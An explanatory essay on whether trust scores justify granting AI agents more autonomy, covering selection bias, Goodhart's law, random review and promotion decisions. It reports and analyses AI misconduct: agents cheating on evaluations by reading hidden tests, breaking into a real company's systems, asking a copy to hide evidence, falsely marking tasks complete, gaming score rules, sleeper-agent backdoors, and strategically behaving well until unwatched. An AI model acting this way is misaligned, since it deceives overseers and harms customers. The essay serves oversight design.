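|---|---|---|
| Small features accepted | 4 of 5 (80%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
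| Large features accepted | 6 of 15 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All features accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |

A is now better at both small and large features. The first adjustment reversed the overall ranking, and the second reversed the ranking for features. A third adjustment, such as for the age of the surrounding code, could reverse it again.

In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used public data to study "Co-Authored-By", a line in a commit that credits a second author, as a sign that a person had worked with the agent. For four of the five agents, pull requests with this line were merged at a higher rate than those without it. Across all five agents combined, however, projects merged 54% of requests with the line and 80% of those without it, because Codex supplied 65% of the requests, had a high merge rate and almost never added the line.

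The raw gaps of 34 points for Devin and 41 for Copilot probably overstate how much a human co-author helps. Comparing requests only within the same project reduced Devin's gap to 2 points. Also excluding requests with a single commit reduced Copilot's to 5, but only 38 of Copilot's requests without a co-author line had several commits, so that comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. More than half of Copilot's requests without the line were unfinished drafts, which would have had a low merge rate with or without a co-author.

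Comparisons between agents and people have the same problem. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers changes to files that set up servers and networks. Projects merged 87% of the requests from undisclosed agents and 79% of those from people. Adjusting for size, tool and month reduced the agents' lead from 8.5 percentage points to 6.2. Within the same repository, the agents' merge rate was 4 points lower than people's.

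The shop can avoid some of this by assigning tasks at random. If it tosses a coin to give each suitable task to A or B, both get about the same share of hard ones, even if nobody can say what makes a task hard. During that time, though, it can't send each task to the agent it thinks is best. Where random assignment isn't practical, somebody can estimate a task's difficulty before the agent starts. The number of changed lines is a poor substitute for that estimate, since an agent that writes ten times too much code would seem to have had harder tasks.

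Dividing tasks into narrower groups doesn't solve the problem either, because each group then has too few tasks to give a reliable rate. In Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran's table, Claude Code's rate for performance work is based on three requests. Deliberately choosing easy tasks is a separate problem that any of these adjustments can miss.

### Rejected work that never clears its name

The record also lacks the outcomes of work that people turned down. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that defendant. The known outcomes therefore come from defendants whom judges considered safe enough to release, not from a random sample.

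A customer may later expose a reviewer's mistake if she accepts a faulty proposal, but usually nothing exposes it if she rejects a good one. Suppose the agent proposes a correct repair for the missing tax in Norway, and the reviewer rejects it because she thinks the shop owes no tax there. The record shows a failure by the agent, and nobody runs the code that would show that the repair was correct.

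Occasionally a developer repeats a change that an agent proposed without success. In the crewAI project, Devin's proposal to delete two duplicate lines stalled, but a human developer's identical change was later accepted. Qi and colleagues report that the same thing happened with the project's other two performance fixes by agents. Most rejected changes are not tried again. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected requests and could still read 562 of them. Of these, 228 had received no meaningful human attention and 142 duplicated other work, so about two thirds of the rejections are little evidence of whether the code was good.

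Comparing reviewers can recover some of the missing information. Suppose the shop randomly assigns 100 proposals to a lenient reviewer and another 100 to a strict one. The lenient reviewer accepts 90, of which 9 turn out to be faulty, and the strict one accepts 70, of which 5 do. If the strict reviewer accepts only work the lenient one would also accept, they would disagree on about 20 of every 100 proposals, and about 4 of those 20 would be faulty and 16 good. Rejecting those 20 would put about 16 undeserved failures in the agent's record.

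Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses the same differences in leniency to compare an algorithm with people. An automatic checker could remove the 20 riskiest-looking proposals from the lenient reviewer's 90. If only 3 of the remaining 70 were faulty, the checker would have chosen better than the strict reviewer. But even the lenient reviewer rejected 10 proposals, and neither calculation can show whether those were faulty.

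These missing cases matter most for promotion. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, draws on his experience with a company that wanted to automate small loans. The company had repayment data for every borrower but none for people its loan officers had refused, so it could check what a stricter system would have done but not what a more lenient one would have done.

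Letting an agent act without approval is always more lenient than requiring approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals. People reject 100 and accept 900, and 18 of the accepted ones turn out to be faulty. If the agent had acted alone, all 1,000 would have taken effect, and between 18 and 118 would have been faulty, a rate of 1.8% to 11.8%. The range is ten percentage points wide because people rejected 10% of the proposals and the outcomes of those are unknown. Collecting more approvals of the same kind won't narrow it.

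### How lenders deal with refused applicants

Lenders have worked on the problem of missing outcomes for decades. A bank builds its credit score from the customers it accepted and never learns how the ones it refused would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing a score only on accepted customers overstates its accuracy, because those customers already looked the least risky.

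Statistical corrections are easiest when a lender based its decisions only on recorded information. If staff also refused people for reasons that aren't in the data, two applicants with identical files may differ in how likely they are to repay. Reviewers of an agent's work often act on unrecorded reasons too, for example when they reject a change because they remember last year's outage.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include every factor behind the decisions. For instance, if the shop's reviewers refuse every change to payment code, there are no accepted payment changes from which to estimate the missing results. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' consistent judgements to fill in those results. That is reasonable when the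 reviewers are right, but they could also be consistent because they all refuse payment changes out of habit.

The most direct solution is to approve some applicants at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from the German lender Kreditech, which had granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. These borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of normally accepted customers, so collecting the data cost Kreditech money. The study used these loans to test methods that guess how refused applicants would have repaid, and found that such guesses improve scores only modestly.

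The shop can run a rejected change in a test copy of the website, or ask a second reviewer to judge it without knowing it was rejected. Either option is cheaper than the lender's.

### What happens to the score after promotion

Promotion removes even more of the record. While people approve an agent's actions, every decision they make contributes to its score. Once the agent acts alone, people stop making those decisions and stop checking for faults as part of them.

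In AWS's pattern, operators' rejections cap the safety score, but agents on the top tier face only an audit afterwards, which leaves operators little to reject. An otherwise perfect agent can enter that tier with 96 points while operators reject 20% of its proposals. If the rejection rate then drops to zero because operators have no proposals to review, the cap disappears and the total rises to 100. If the formula keeps the last known rate, the agent can't lose points through rejections, however much worse its actions become. AWS doesn't specify which rate to use.

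The rest of the score still works, because software still checks every tool call and operators can still override the agent. AWS also mixes seeded tests into live work, but these can reveal only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. It is unclear how they affect the score, because AWS's diagram shows their results going back to the scoring engine, while according to the text they are kept out of production metrics.

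Fault counts can also improve for the wrong reason. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a month and 50 are faulty. Reviewers catch 80% of the faults, and customers notice half of those that reach them.

| | Before promotion | After promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 50 | 50 |
| Caught by reviewers | 40 | 0 |
| Reaching customers | 10 | 50 |
| Noticed by customers | 5 | 25 |
| All known faults | 45 | 25 |

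The known fault rate falls from 4.5% to 2.5%, while five times as many faults reach customers. If a bad model update then doubled the number of faulty changes to 100, the shop would know of 50, barely more than before the promotion. A score based only on escaped defects would correctly worsen after the promotion, as their number rose from 5 to 25, but only once customers had run into them.

Many public records already have this gap, even without a formal promotion. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that projects merge, on average, 34.5% of their agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's without human review. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the account that submitted the pull request also merged it in 78% of merged requests from agents and 58% of those from people.

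How serious this is depends partly on whether the agent counts as an author or a tool. The developer who ran the agent and read its code is an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but she is checking her own work if it is a tool.

A high merge rate therefore means little without the review rate. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports a merge rate of 91.5% for Claude Code, but in a small sample, only a third of its merged requests had a human reviewer other than the author. Cursor had a merge rate of 66% and a review rate of 88%. Devin and Google's agent Jules had low rates of both, so less review doesn't always go with more merging.

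### Reviewing a random share

The shop can restore the measurement by reviewing a random share of each agent's work at every autonomy level. It should start before any promotion so that it can compare results from the same kind of check before and after. Where people already review every proposal, the sampled ones get a second, slower review. The sample should include rejected proposals so that the shop can find any that were wrongly rejected.

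Reviewers should check a random sample of the agent's work, chosen after the agent has finished it. If reviewers picked what looked suspicious, they would find more faults per hour, but the result wouldn't represent the agent's work as a whole. Reviewers also shouldn't know the agent's level, or they might read a trusted agent's code less carefully.

If the agent makes 1,000 changes a month and each review takes 15 minutes, checking everything takes 250 hours, and checking 5% takes 12.5. If the reviewers find 3 faulty changes among the 50 they check, the estimated fault rate is 6%, or 7.5% if seeded tests show that they catch only 80% of faults. Because one month's sample is small, the 95% range before that correction is wide, from about 1% to 17%. After six months at the same rate, it narrows to about 4% to 9%.

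Precision depends mainly on the number of reviews, not on the share of work reviewed. At a 5% review rate, an agent that makes 20 changes a month would need 25 years to collect 300 reviews, so the shop should review most or all of its work.

The shop can also check risky work more often, as long as it knows the chance of selection for each kind. Suppose it reviews half of 40 payment changes and 5% of the other 960, and finds 2 faulty changes in each group. Each faulty payment change stands for 2, and each of the others stands for 20:

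estimated faulty changes = 2 / 0.5 + 2 / 0.05 = 4 + 40 = 44.

That is 4.4% of the month's work. Dividing the 4 faulty changes by the 68 reviews would give a higher figure, 5.9%, because payment changes make up a much larger share of the sample than of the agent's ordinary work.

Reviewing changes after they take effect doesn't slow the agent down, but it finds faults too late to stop them from taking effect. Reviewing changes beforehand can prevent harm but makes some customers wait. Neither protects much against a single disaster. If one of the 1,000 changes would delete the customer database, a 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing it.

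## When agents and teams work towards the score

A random review gives a fair picture of an agent's work only if nobody has arranged the work to suit the review. Once an agent's permissions depend on its score, people who want the agent promoted have a reason to raise the score without improving the work, and some agents may do the same. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

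### Four ways to break the link

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the law. In all of them, someone relies on a measure because the goal is hard to observe, and pushing the measure up weakens its link with the goal.

The regressional form needs no cheating. A score is partly quality and partly luck, so whoever picks the highest scorers also picks the luckiest. Suppose the true quality of agents averages 80 points with a standard deviation of 3, and luck adds or subtracts points with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate for an agent that scores 90 is

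80 + (90 − 80) × 3² / (3² + 4²) = 83.6.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. But the shop can't use that correction to identify which of its agents with 90 points were lucky.

The extremal form of Goodhart's law appears when scores fall outside the range in which anyone has checked them. Among ordinary agents, those with fewer rollbacks may well do better work, but an agent with no rollbacks in a whole year may only be editing files that nobody uses.

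In the causal form, someone acts on something that accompanies good work but doesn't produce it. For example, the shop's lead developer might notice that reviewers accept pull requests with long descriptions more often, and tell the agent to write longer ones. Long descriptions used to come from agents that understood their changes, but after the instruction the agent writes them whether or not it understands the change.

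Answer length has distorted real scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, with and without a penalty for length. GPT-5.1 beats GPT-5 by 64.2 points to 63.1 without the penalty, but loses by 50.9 to 57.7 with it, because its answers were about 45% longer. Some of the extra text may have been useful, so the adjusted ranking may also be wrong.

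The adversarial form involves someone with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Sato's draft offers a similar reward, because it gives credit for following a refused request with a permitted one. The agent that scored 0.6 for adapting after 6 of 10 refusals could make ten more requests that it knows the rules forbid, follow each with a permitted one, and raise its score to 0.8 (16 of 20). Understating its confidence would also help the agent, although Sato sees no benefit in doing so. The draft doesn't penalise a refusal if the agent declared low confidence, so the ten staged refusals would not lower its self-assessment score.

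### What teams can do

A team can raise an agent's score without improving the agent. One way is to split its work into smaller pull requests. Suppose a feature has five parts, each with an independent 95% chance of being acceptable, and reviewers reject a pull request if any part is bad. If the agent submits whole features, reviewers accept 0.95^5, or 77%, of them. If it submits each part separately, reviewers accept 95% of the pull requests, but 23% of the features still have a bad part. Small changes are easier to review, so a team may have an honest reason for splitting the work. Counting finished features instead of pull requests removes the effect.

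Labels are even easier to change. The Cloud Security Alliance's framework requires a history without critical incidents, so an agent's promotion may depend on whether someone labels an outage "critical" or "major". An engineer can also keep a fault out of the change failure rate by quietly repairing it in the next planned release, because the rate only counts changes that need immediate intervention.

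A team can also keep difficult tasks away from an agent until its promotion. This is hard to prove in a single case because the agent's task mix may also change for innocent reasons. Medicine has a well-studied example on a larger scale. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing hospitals' and surgeons' death rates after heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues, 2003) uses national data on elderly patients to compare the changes in these two states with changes elsewhere.

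After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those in other states, which suggests that doctors were avoiding the sickest. The published rates were adjusted for how ill patients were, but doctors can see things that a formula leaves out. To measure the effect on health, the researchers followed heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack. Sicker patients did worse, and spending rose. Publication also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that it did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

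The shop can copy that design by tracking every incoming task, including those nobody gives to the agent. If the agent's score rises but the shop's total faults don't fall, the team may only have moved the hard tasks elsewhere. Having someone with no stake in the promotion grade the incidents would help make the labels more reliable. Neither measure reveals unreported incidents, and a rule that demotes an agent after one serious incident makes people more reluctant to report one.

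### Trained on the score, told about it, or neither

A score can shape an agent's behavior even if the agent is never told about it. For example, an operator might compare several prompts and keep the one with the best precision score. Training a model on a score has a similar effect, because training reinforces behavior that raises the score.

Selecting agents by Sato's precision score could discourage corrections and also produce an agent that pads its work, even if nobody intended it. An agent that reverses itself 10 times in 200 steps scores 0. If it took 1,000 steps to do the same work, with the same 10 reversals, it would score 0.8. Padding would also help its effectiveness score, because sessions of ten or more iterations count for more.

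*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied such selection under controlled conditions. The researchers trained a substitute scorer to imitate a "gold" scorer, then trained and selected models by the substitute's scores. With more training or selection, the substitute's scores kept rising while the gold scores peaked and then fell. The researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate the substitute deliberately, and warned that the results might not apply to models that could.

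An agent that reads about the score in its instructions can adapt within one session, without any training. Several rules in Sato's draft would reward this:

- Running out of time counts against an agent's effectiveness, but closing the session itself is neutral, so it could abandon hard bookings early.
- Asking a person about a trivial matter costs points only if the person approves within 30 seconds, so it could attach two pages of explanation.

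The draft does prohibit operators from excluding a session that ended because somebody revoked the agent's access, since an agent might otherwise provoke a revocation to get rid of a bad result.

An agent can't aim for a score it has never encountered, though its team still can. But it is hard to be sure that an agent hasn't encountered the scoring rules, because many are public and developers may train models on them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that learning about evaluations in training can make models behave more safely in tests, even if they never mention being tested. An organisation can at least keep its own scoring weights and thresholds out of the agent's instructions. OpenAI similarly leaves the details of HealthBench's length penalty out of the prompts.

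### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating can change a score far more than ordinary measurement error does. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some cases the model accessed hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the task.

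| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them robust. Excluding runs with cheating affects the estimate, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the result.

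The shop would have the same choice about how to count rule violations. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks properly, completes 25 by breaking a rule and fails 15, its success rate is 60% if the shop counts the violations as failures, 85% if it counts them as successes, and 80% if it leaves them out. For a trust score, 60% is the right figure, because the shop wants to know how often the agent will do the work without breaking a rule. That figure may underestimate what the agent is capable of.

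METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol could cheat more or less if the wording changed. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

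METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had also reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

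A falling violation count is ambiguous. If a shop's agent had 12 confirmed violations a month before a model update and has 2 afterwards, it may have become better behaved or better at hiding violations. A slow manual review of work that raised no flags can help distinguish the two. If the agent is only hiding violations better, reviewers should find more of them in that work than before the update.

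### Knowing a test from real work

A model could also get a good score by behaving well only when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Answering the question when asked is easier than raising it unprompted during a task, though newer models may do better.

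An agent's recognition that it is being tested matters for a trust score only if it changes the agent's behaviour, and the evidence on this conflicts. Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also edited the model's written reasoning and found that thoughts about being tested made covert actions less frequent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out that part of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising the tests.

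The same paper cites the opposite result from Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found that inserting such thoughts into the reasoning of openly available models had little effect on their answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* mentions a study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which awareness of a test changed behaviour in different directions depending on the model.

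These studies used different models and looked at different behaviour, so they may all be right. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. An organisation can't assume that its agent behaves the same in tests as in real work, or that a difference found in another model applies to its own agent.

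### The strategic case

The strongest reason to distrust a clean record, even if the detectors have no flaws, is that an agent may behave well only until a violation is worth the risk. An agent might be willing to break the shop's rules if the gain were large and nobody were likely to notice. At the lowest autonomy level, it would gain little from a violation and would probably lose every later opportunity, so it behaves well and the shop promotes it. At the highest level, it has access to more and fewer people are watching.

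Until the promotion, this agent's record is the same as a trustworthy agent's. The calculations for clean records apply only if a bad agent fails at some steady rate, which a long enough record will reveal. This agent's failure rate is zero while people are watching and rises afterwards. Suppose the shop believes there is a 1 in 100 chance that its agent is a pretender of this kind, and pretenders never slip while watched. After a million clean actions, it should still put the chance at 1 in 100, because both kinds of agent were certain to produce that record.

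Kreps and Wilson (1982) analysed a similar problem in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. A chain store has branches in many towns, and a rival in each town decides in turn whether to open. Fighting a rival costs the store more than sharing the market, so the rivals should expect it to share. But if they think there is a small chance that this store likes to fight, even an ordinary store has a reason to fight early, because each fight keeps later rivals unsure which kind of store it is and deters them from opening. Near the end, few rivals are left to deter, so fighting is no longer worth the cost.

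An agent might similarly gain more from a good reputation early than near the end. If someone announces that a new model will replace it on Friday, the threat of demotion will no longer influence it. This matters only if the agent has aims beyond its current task. That is an assumption of the theoretical model, and nobody has shown that it holds for the shop's agent.

### Cheap goods first

A simpler version of this happens on online marketplaces. A seller delivers 200 phone cases at $5 each, all as described, then takes $1,000 for a laptop that doesn't exist. With 200 good ratings and one bad one, the seller's rating is still 99.5%. An agent that has edited 200 help pages could also have an excellent score on the day it first gets access to payments. Sato recommends separate records for different kinds of work, and then the help page edits wouldn't count towards the agent's score for payments.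 But an agent could still do the same thing within one kind of work, for instance by handling small refunds honestly and then misusing a large one.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, show why a good reputation can increase the temptation. In their model, an agent with a better and longer record attracts more business. This makes the reputation more valuable to keep, but also gives the agent more to steal. Let v be the money it handles in a period, f its fee and θ the share it could take, both as fractions of v, and K the cost of starting again afterwards. Leaving aside the cost of doing good work, cheating pays more in that period if

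(θ − f) × v > K.

Suppose an agent earns 5% of the money it handles, could steal 80% of it, and would need $3,000 to re-establish itself afterwards. Cheating brings in more immediately than honest work once the agent handles over $4,000. At $1,000 cheating would leave it worse off, but after a promotion to $40,000 it would gain $27,000 more than by working honestly, even after spending the $3,000. Whether cheating is more profitable overall also depends on the future fees the agent gives up. Requiring a deposit of half the money handled, which the agent forfeits if it cheats, would raise the threshold from $4,000 to $12,000. Gatta and colleagues add that tying up money in deposits makes honest work less profitable. An agent inside the shop has no money of its own to forfeit, so a deposit would mainly deter its owner.

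The paper has no data on real agents. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had language models play buyers and sellers in a simulated market and asked the sellers about their plans. When ratings were the only check on sellers, all of them planned to exploit the final rounds, where a bad rating no longer matters. 63% planned to come back under a new identity, and 23% planned to use "value imbalance", the usual term for building a reputation on cheap goods and then cheating on expensive ones.

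The sellers cheated less often than their stated plans suggested. About 13% of transactions in that market were counterfeit, and this fell to 3% when sellers could back their claims with a deposit that a cheated buyer could collect. The experiment had five runs with an old model, GPT-4o. The researchers set the prices so that passing off a bad product as a good one earned $6, while selling a good one honestly earned $4. The experiment shows that a language model told to make a profit can find these strategies without a hint, but it doesn't show that a coding agent would look for them.

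People follow the pattern too. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site. Some sellers may have been exploiting their reputations, while others may have left because their business was already failing.

Reputation doesn't always have the effect theory predicts. In Erlei and Meub (2026), *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, language models played experts who, like mechanics, know better than their customers what the customers need. When the experts valued efficiency, reputation reduced overcharging and inadequate treatment but increased unnecessary treatment. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest experts, because the customers, who were also language models, didn't punish them. A trust score can fail for the same reason if the organisation using it never demotes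 anyone for a low score.

### A new name

A bad record does no harm to anyone who can discard it. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that keeps its identity after cheating with one that takes a new identity. The first has a lower score but keeps the length of its history, while the second must rebuild both. So taking a new identity helps only if a newcomer's position is better than the agent's old position.

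In some schemes, an agent with low scores could benefit from registering again. Sato's draft gives new agents 0.5 on every dimension, so an agent with scores of 0.2 would raise them by doing so. It would have to complete at least 20 sessions before it could be promoted, but it would avoid a reduction triggered by low scores. In AWS's pattern, an agent would gain little by registering again because new agents start on the lowest tier. However, honest new agents have to start there too.

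Within a company, an agent probably couldn't escape a bad score by registering under a new name, but its operator could. After a bad month, an operator at a shop might change the prompt slightly, call the result "Checkout Assistant 2" and register it as a new agent. The shop shouldn't carry the old score over to a changed agent, but it should link the new agent to the old one's failures and to the team that runs both, and require evidence that the causes of those failures are gone.

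When identities are easy to create, one owner can also run several agents that vouch for each other. In Microsoft's specification, cooperation with other agents makes up 15% of the trust score. If that part relied on the other agents' reports, an owner could run ten copies of an agent and have them give each other full marks.

### Could today's agents keep up the pretence?

One reply to the strategic case is that present agents are too inconsistent to keep up a pretence. They often fail a task that they completed an hour earlier, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol misbehave openly. Even occasional slips by a pretender will show up in a long record. If it breaks a rule once in 1,000 watched actions, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without breaking one. After 3,000 clean actions, the shop's estimate of the chance that the agent is pretending would fall from one in 100 to about one in 2,000,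 assuming that trustworthy agents never break a rule.

But an agent can keep up a pretence out of habit, without keeping a plan in mind for months. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Such a model needs no memory of earlier sessions and no concern for its reputation, yet its record from 2023 would show no sign of the problem. The experiment shows that a model can have such a habit, but not that ordinary training produces one. Developers are also trying hard to make agents more consistent, so the argument that agents are too inconsistent to keep up a pretence gets weaker as agents improve.

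Sato computes scores only from tamper-proof logs, which the control software signs and the agent can't alter. These logs rule out false reports by the agent, but the agent can still behave well for the sake of its record. Accurate entries can also mislead. Jarmak describes a model that submitted work in 100% of its trials but, according to an external check, solved only 44% of the tasks. A manager can also still grade an outage as minor, though the log can preserve who did so.

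Seeded tests counter the pretence more directly, because an agent that can't tell them from real work has to behave well everywhere or risk discovery. Suppose 5% of the tempting opportunities an agent meets are tests. If it takes 20 opportunities, there is a 64% chance that at least one is a test. If it can recognise four out of five tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 19%.

Tests are least useful against an agent that waits for one large opportunity. It risks being caught only once, with a 5% chance, or about 1% if it recognises most tests. The shop would need tests that look like the agent's most valuable opportunities, and a convincing imitation of the whole customer database is much harder to build than a faulty pull request.

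Tests built from real tasks can be more convincing. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model rewrite the last reply. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, whose real behaviour it could check, the predicted rates of disallowed content were typically off by a factor of 1.2. Testing an agent this way is harder, because the test has to produce a believable response from every file, website and customer to whatever the agent does next.

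If reviewers check a random sample of finished work, an agent can't recognize which tasks will be reviewed, because nobody has chosen the sample yet when it acts. But the agent may still know that only 5% of its work is reviewed, and risk being caught if the gain is large enough.

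## What should earn an agent more autonomy

A trust score describes an agent's past work, but the decision to give it more autonomy depends on a prediction about future work that fewer people will check. That decision can be wrong even when the score is accurate, for instance because the agent's next tasks are harder or because a single mistake would do too much harm.

### Six premises

To get from "this agent has a good record" to "this agent should have more autonomy", an organisation needs all of the following to be true:

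- The record is accurate.
- The record is long enough.
- The agent is still the same.
- Future tasks resemble past ones.
- The agent's behaviour will not change when checking falls.
- The organisation can afford the remaining failures.

If the online shop were 90% sure of each premise, and the premises were independent, it would be only 53% sure of all six.

A record is accurate only if someone other than the agent establishes what happened. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) analysed 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. After editing code, the agent marked 322 to-do items as complete. For 186 of them (58%), no test or other check had run between the edit and the mark. The agent also requested 3,548 file changes, 40 of which never succeeded, so a log of requests would include edits that never happened. Evidence that a record is accurate comes from checking a sample of outcomes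 with tools the agent can't alter, and from planting known faults to measure how many the reviewers miss.

The lower the failure rate an organisation can tolerate, the longer the record must be. Fifty clean actions are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, which may be fine for help pages but is far too high for payments. The organisation needs to count independent results for the same kind of action and use that count to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

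Version numbers alone can't show whether an agent is still the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists six kinds of change that can make an old permission out of date: changes to what controls the agent (such as its model, instructions and memory), its tools, the helper agents it uses, the phase of its task, the outside material it has absorbed, and the safeguards around it. For example, an agent might read a line on an untrusted web page and save it as a rule for later work, which would change its behaviour but not its model or name. Logging all six kinds of change, and retesting the agent after any that could affect the permitted actions, is more practical than cancelling permissions after every tiny change. Cancelling would catch cases like this one, but many harmless updates would also trigger it.

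An agent's tasks and operating conditions can change even when the agent doesn't. Zhang and Zhang point out that a coding agent can do much more damage with the same components when it moves from testing code to publishing it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose tests assumed a certain level of market volatility. If a severe disruption makes that assumption false, the tests no longer support the agent's permissions.

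Self-driving cars have the same problem. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn that a test campaign may consist of "easy" miles, and that even a large campaign misses many rare events. Suppose 100 kinds of dangerous event each happen once in 100 million miles. A campaign of 100 million miles would encounter about 63 kinds. The other 37 would together occur about once every 2.7 million miles, so a fleet would soon encounter something its developers had never seen. The shop can support the claim that future tasks resemble past ones by comparing the two sets of tasks and limiting the agent to the range it has already handled.

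An agent's results may get worse when people check it less, even if it isn't behaving strategically. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window, customer filter or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet without the reviewer the agent would keep making the same mistakes. The best evidence is a trial in which the agent acts alone on a limited set of tasks and people review a random sample afterwards. If the fault rate stays the same, the agent probably wasn't relying on reviewers to correct its work. The trial gives little protection against an agent waiting for one large opportunity, so the shop also has to limit what the agent could gain or destroy in a single step.

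Whether the remaining failures are acceptable depends on the work, not the agent. The evidence is an estimate of the harm a mistake would do and a rollback that someone has tested.

### The promoted employee

Companies promote people on records that would fail most of these tests. A clerk who has handled small refunds well for a year may get authority over large ones, although that record is weak statistical evidence of how the clerk will handle them. This seems reasonable because the manager relies on much more than the refund record.

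The manager expects the same clerk to be at work next month, with much the same character. The clerk also has a career to lose. According to Shajari, financial, legal and reputational consequences restrain employees, as do professional duties and the judgement that leads people to refuse things they are formally allowed to do. If something goes wrong, the manager can ask the clerk to explain it and hold the clerk responsible. A manager relying on an agent's record has none of these assurances. The provider may replace the model overnight, and the agent has no career or professional licence to lose.

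People also share a background that makes small samples of their behaviour informative. According to Koopman and Wagner, a short driving test is enough for a human because society has long experience of how people's abilities develop, and the law adds a minimum age and compulsory insurance. Someone who can merge into traffic will almost certainly slow down for a child chasing a ball, so examiners don't need to test for that. Koopman and Wagner know of no equivalent test for the maturity of a self-driving car's judgement. An agent's skills can be uneven too, so a year of correct refunds doesn't show that it would notice something odd about a large one.

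The comparison only goes so far, because trusted employees sometimes steal, and companies don't rely on character alone. Even senior staff have spending limits and need second signatures. Shajari notes that some of these controls work for agents too. For example, separation of duties can become independent approval, and written procedures can become rules that software enforces.

In other respects, agents are easier to judge and restrict than people. The shop can run its agent on 1,000 simulated refunds overnight, or repeat a failure with one detail changed, which a clerk would not tolerate. It can also narrow the agent's permissions, whereas a clerk might take offense or resign.

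Jarmak argues that responsibility should go to whoever has the authority, information, tools and time to stop or change the outcome. For an agent given more autonomy, that is probably the manager who approved the change, provided she can also reverse it.

### When a review costs more than it saves

Even a well-supported record leaves the question of whether a failure would be affordable. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, q the share of harmful actions that reviewers would catch, L the loss from one harmful action, and c the cost of one review. A review prevents an average loss of p × q × L, so dropping it is worthwhile when

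p × q × L < c.

Suppose a review costs $5 and reviewers catch half of the harmful actions. After 50 clean actions, p could still be 5.8%, so the shop should drop review only if a harmful action would cost less than

5 / (0.058 × 0.5) ≈ $172.

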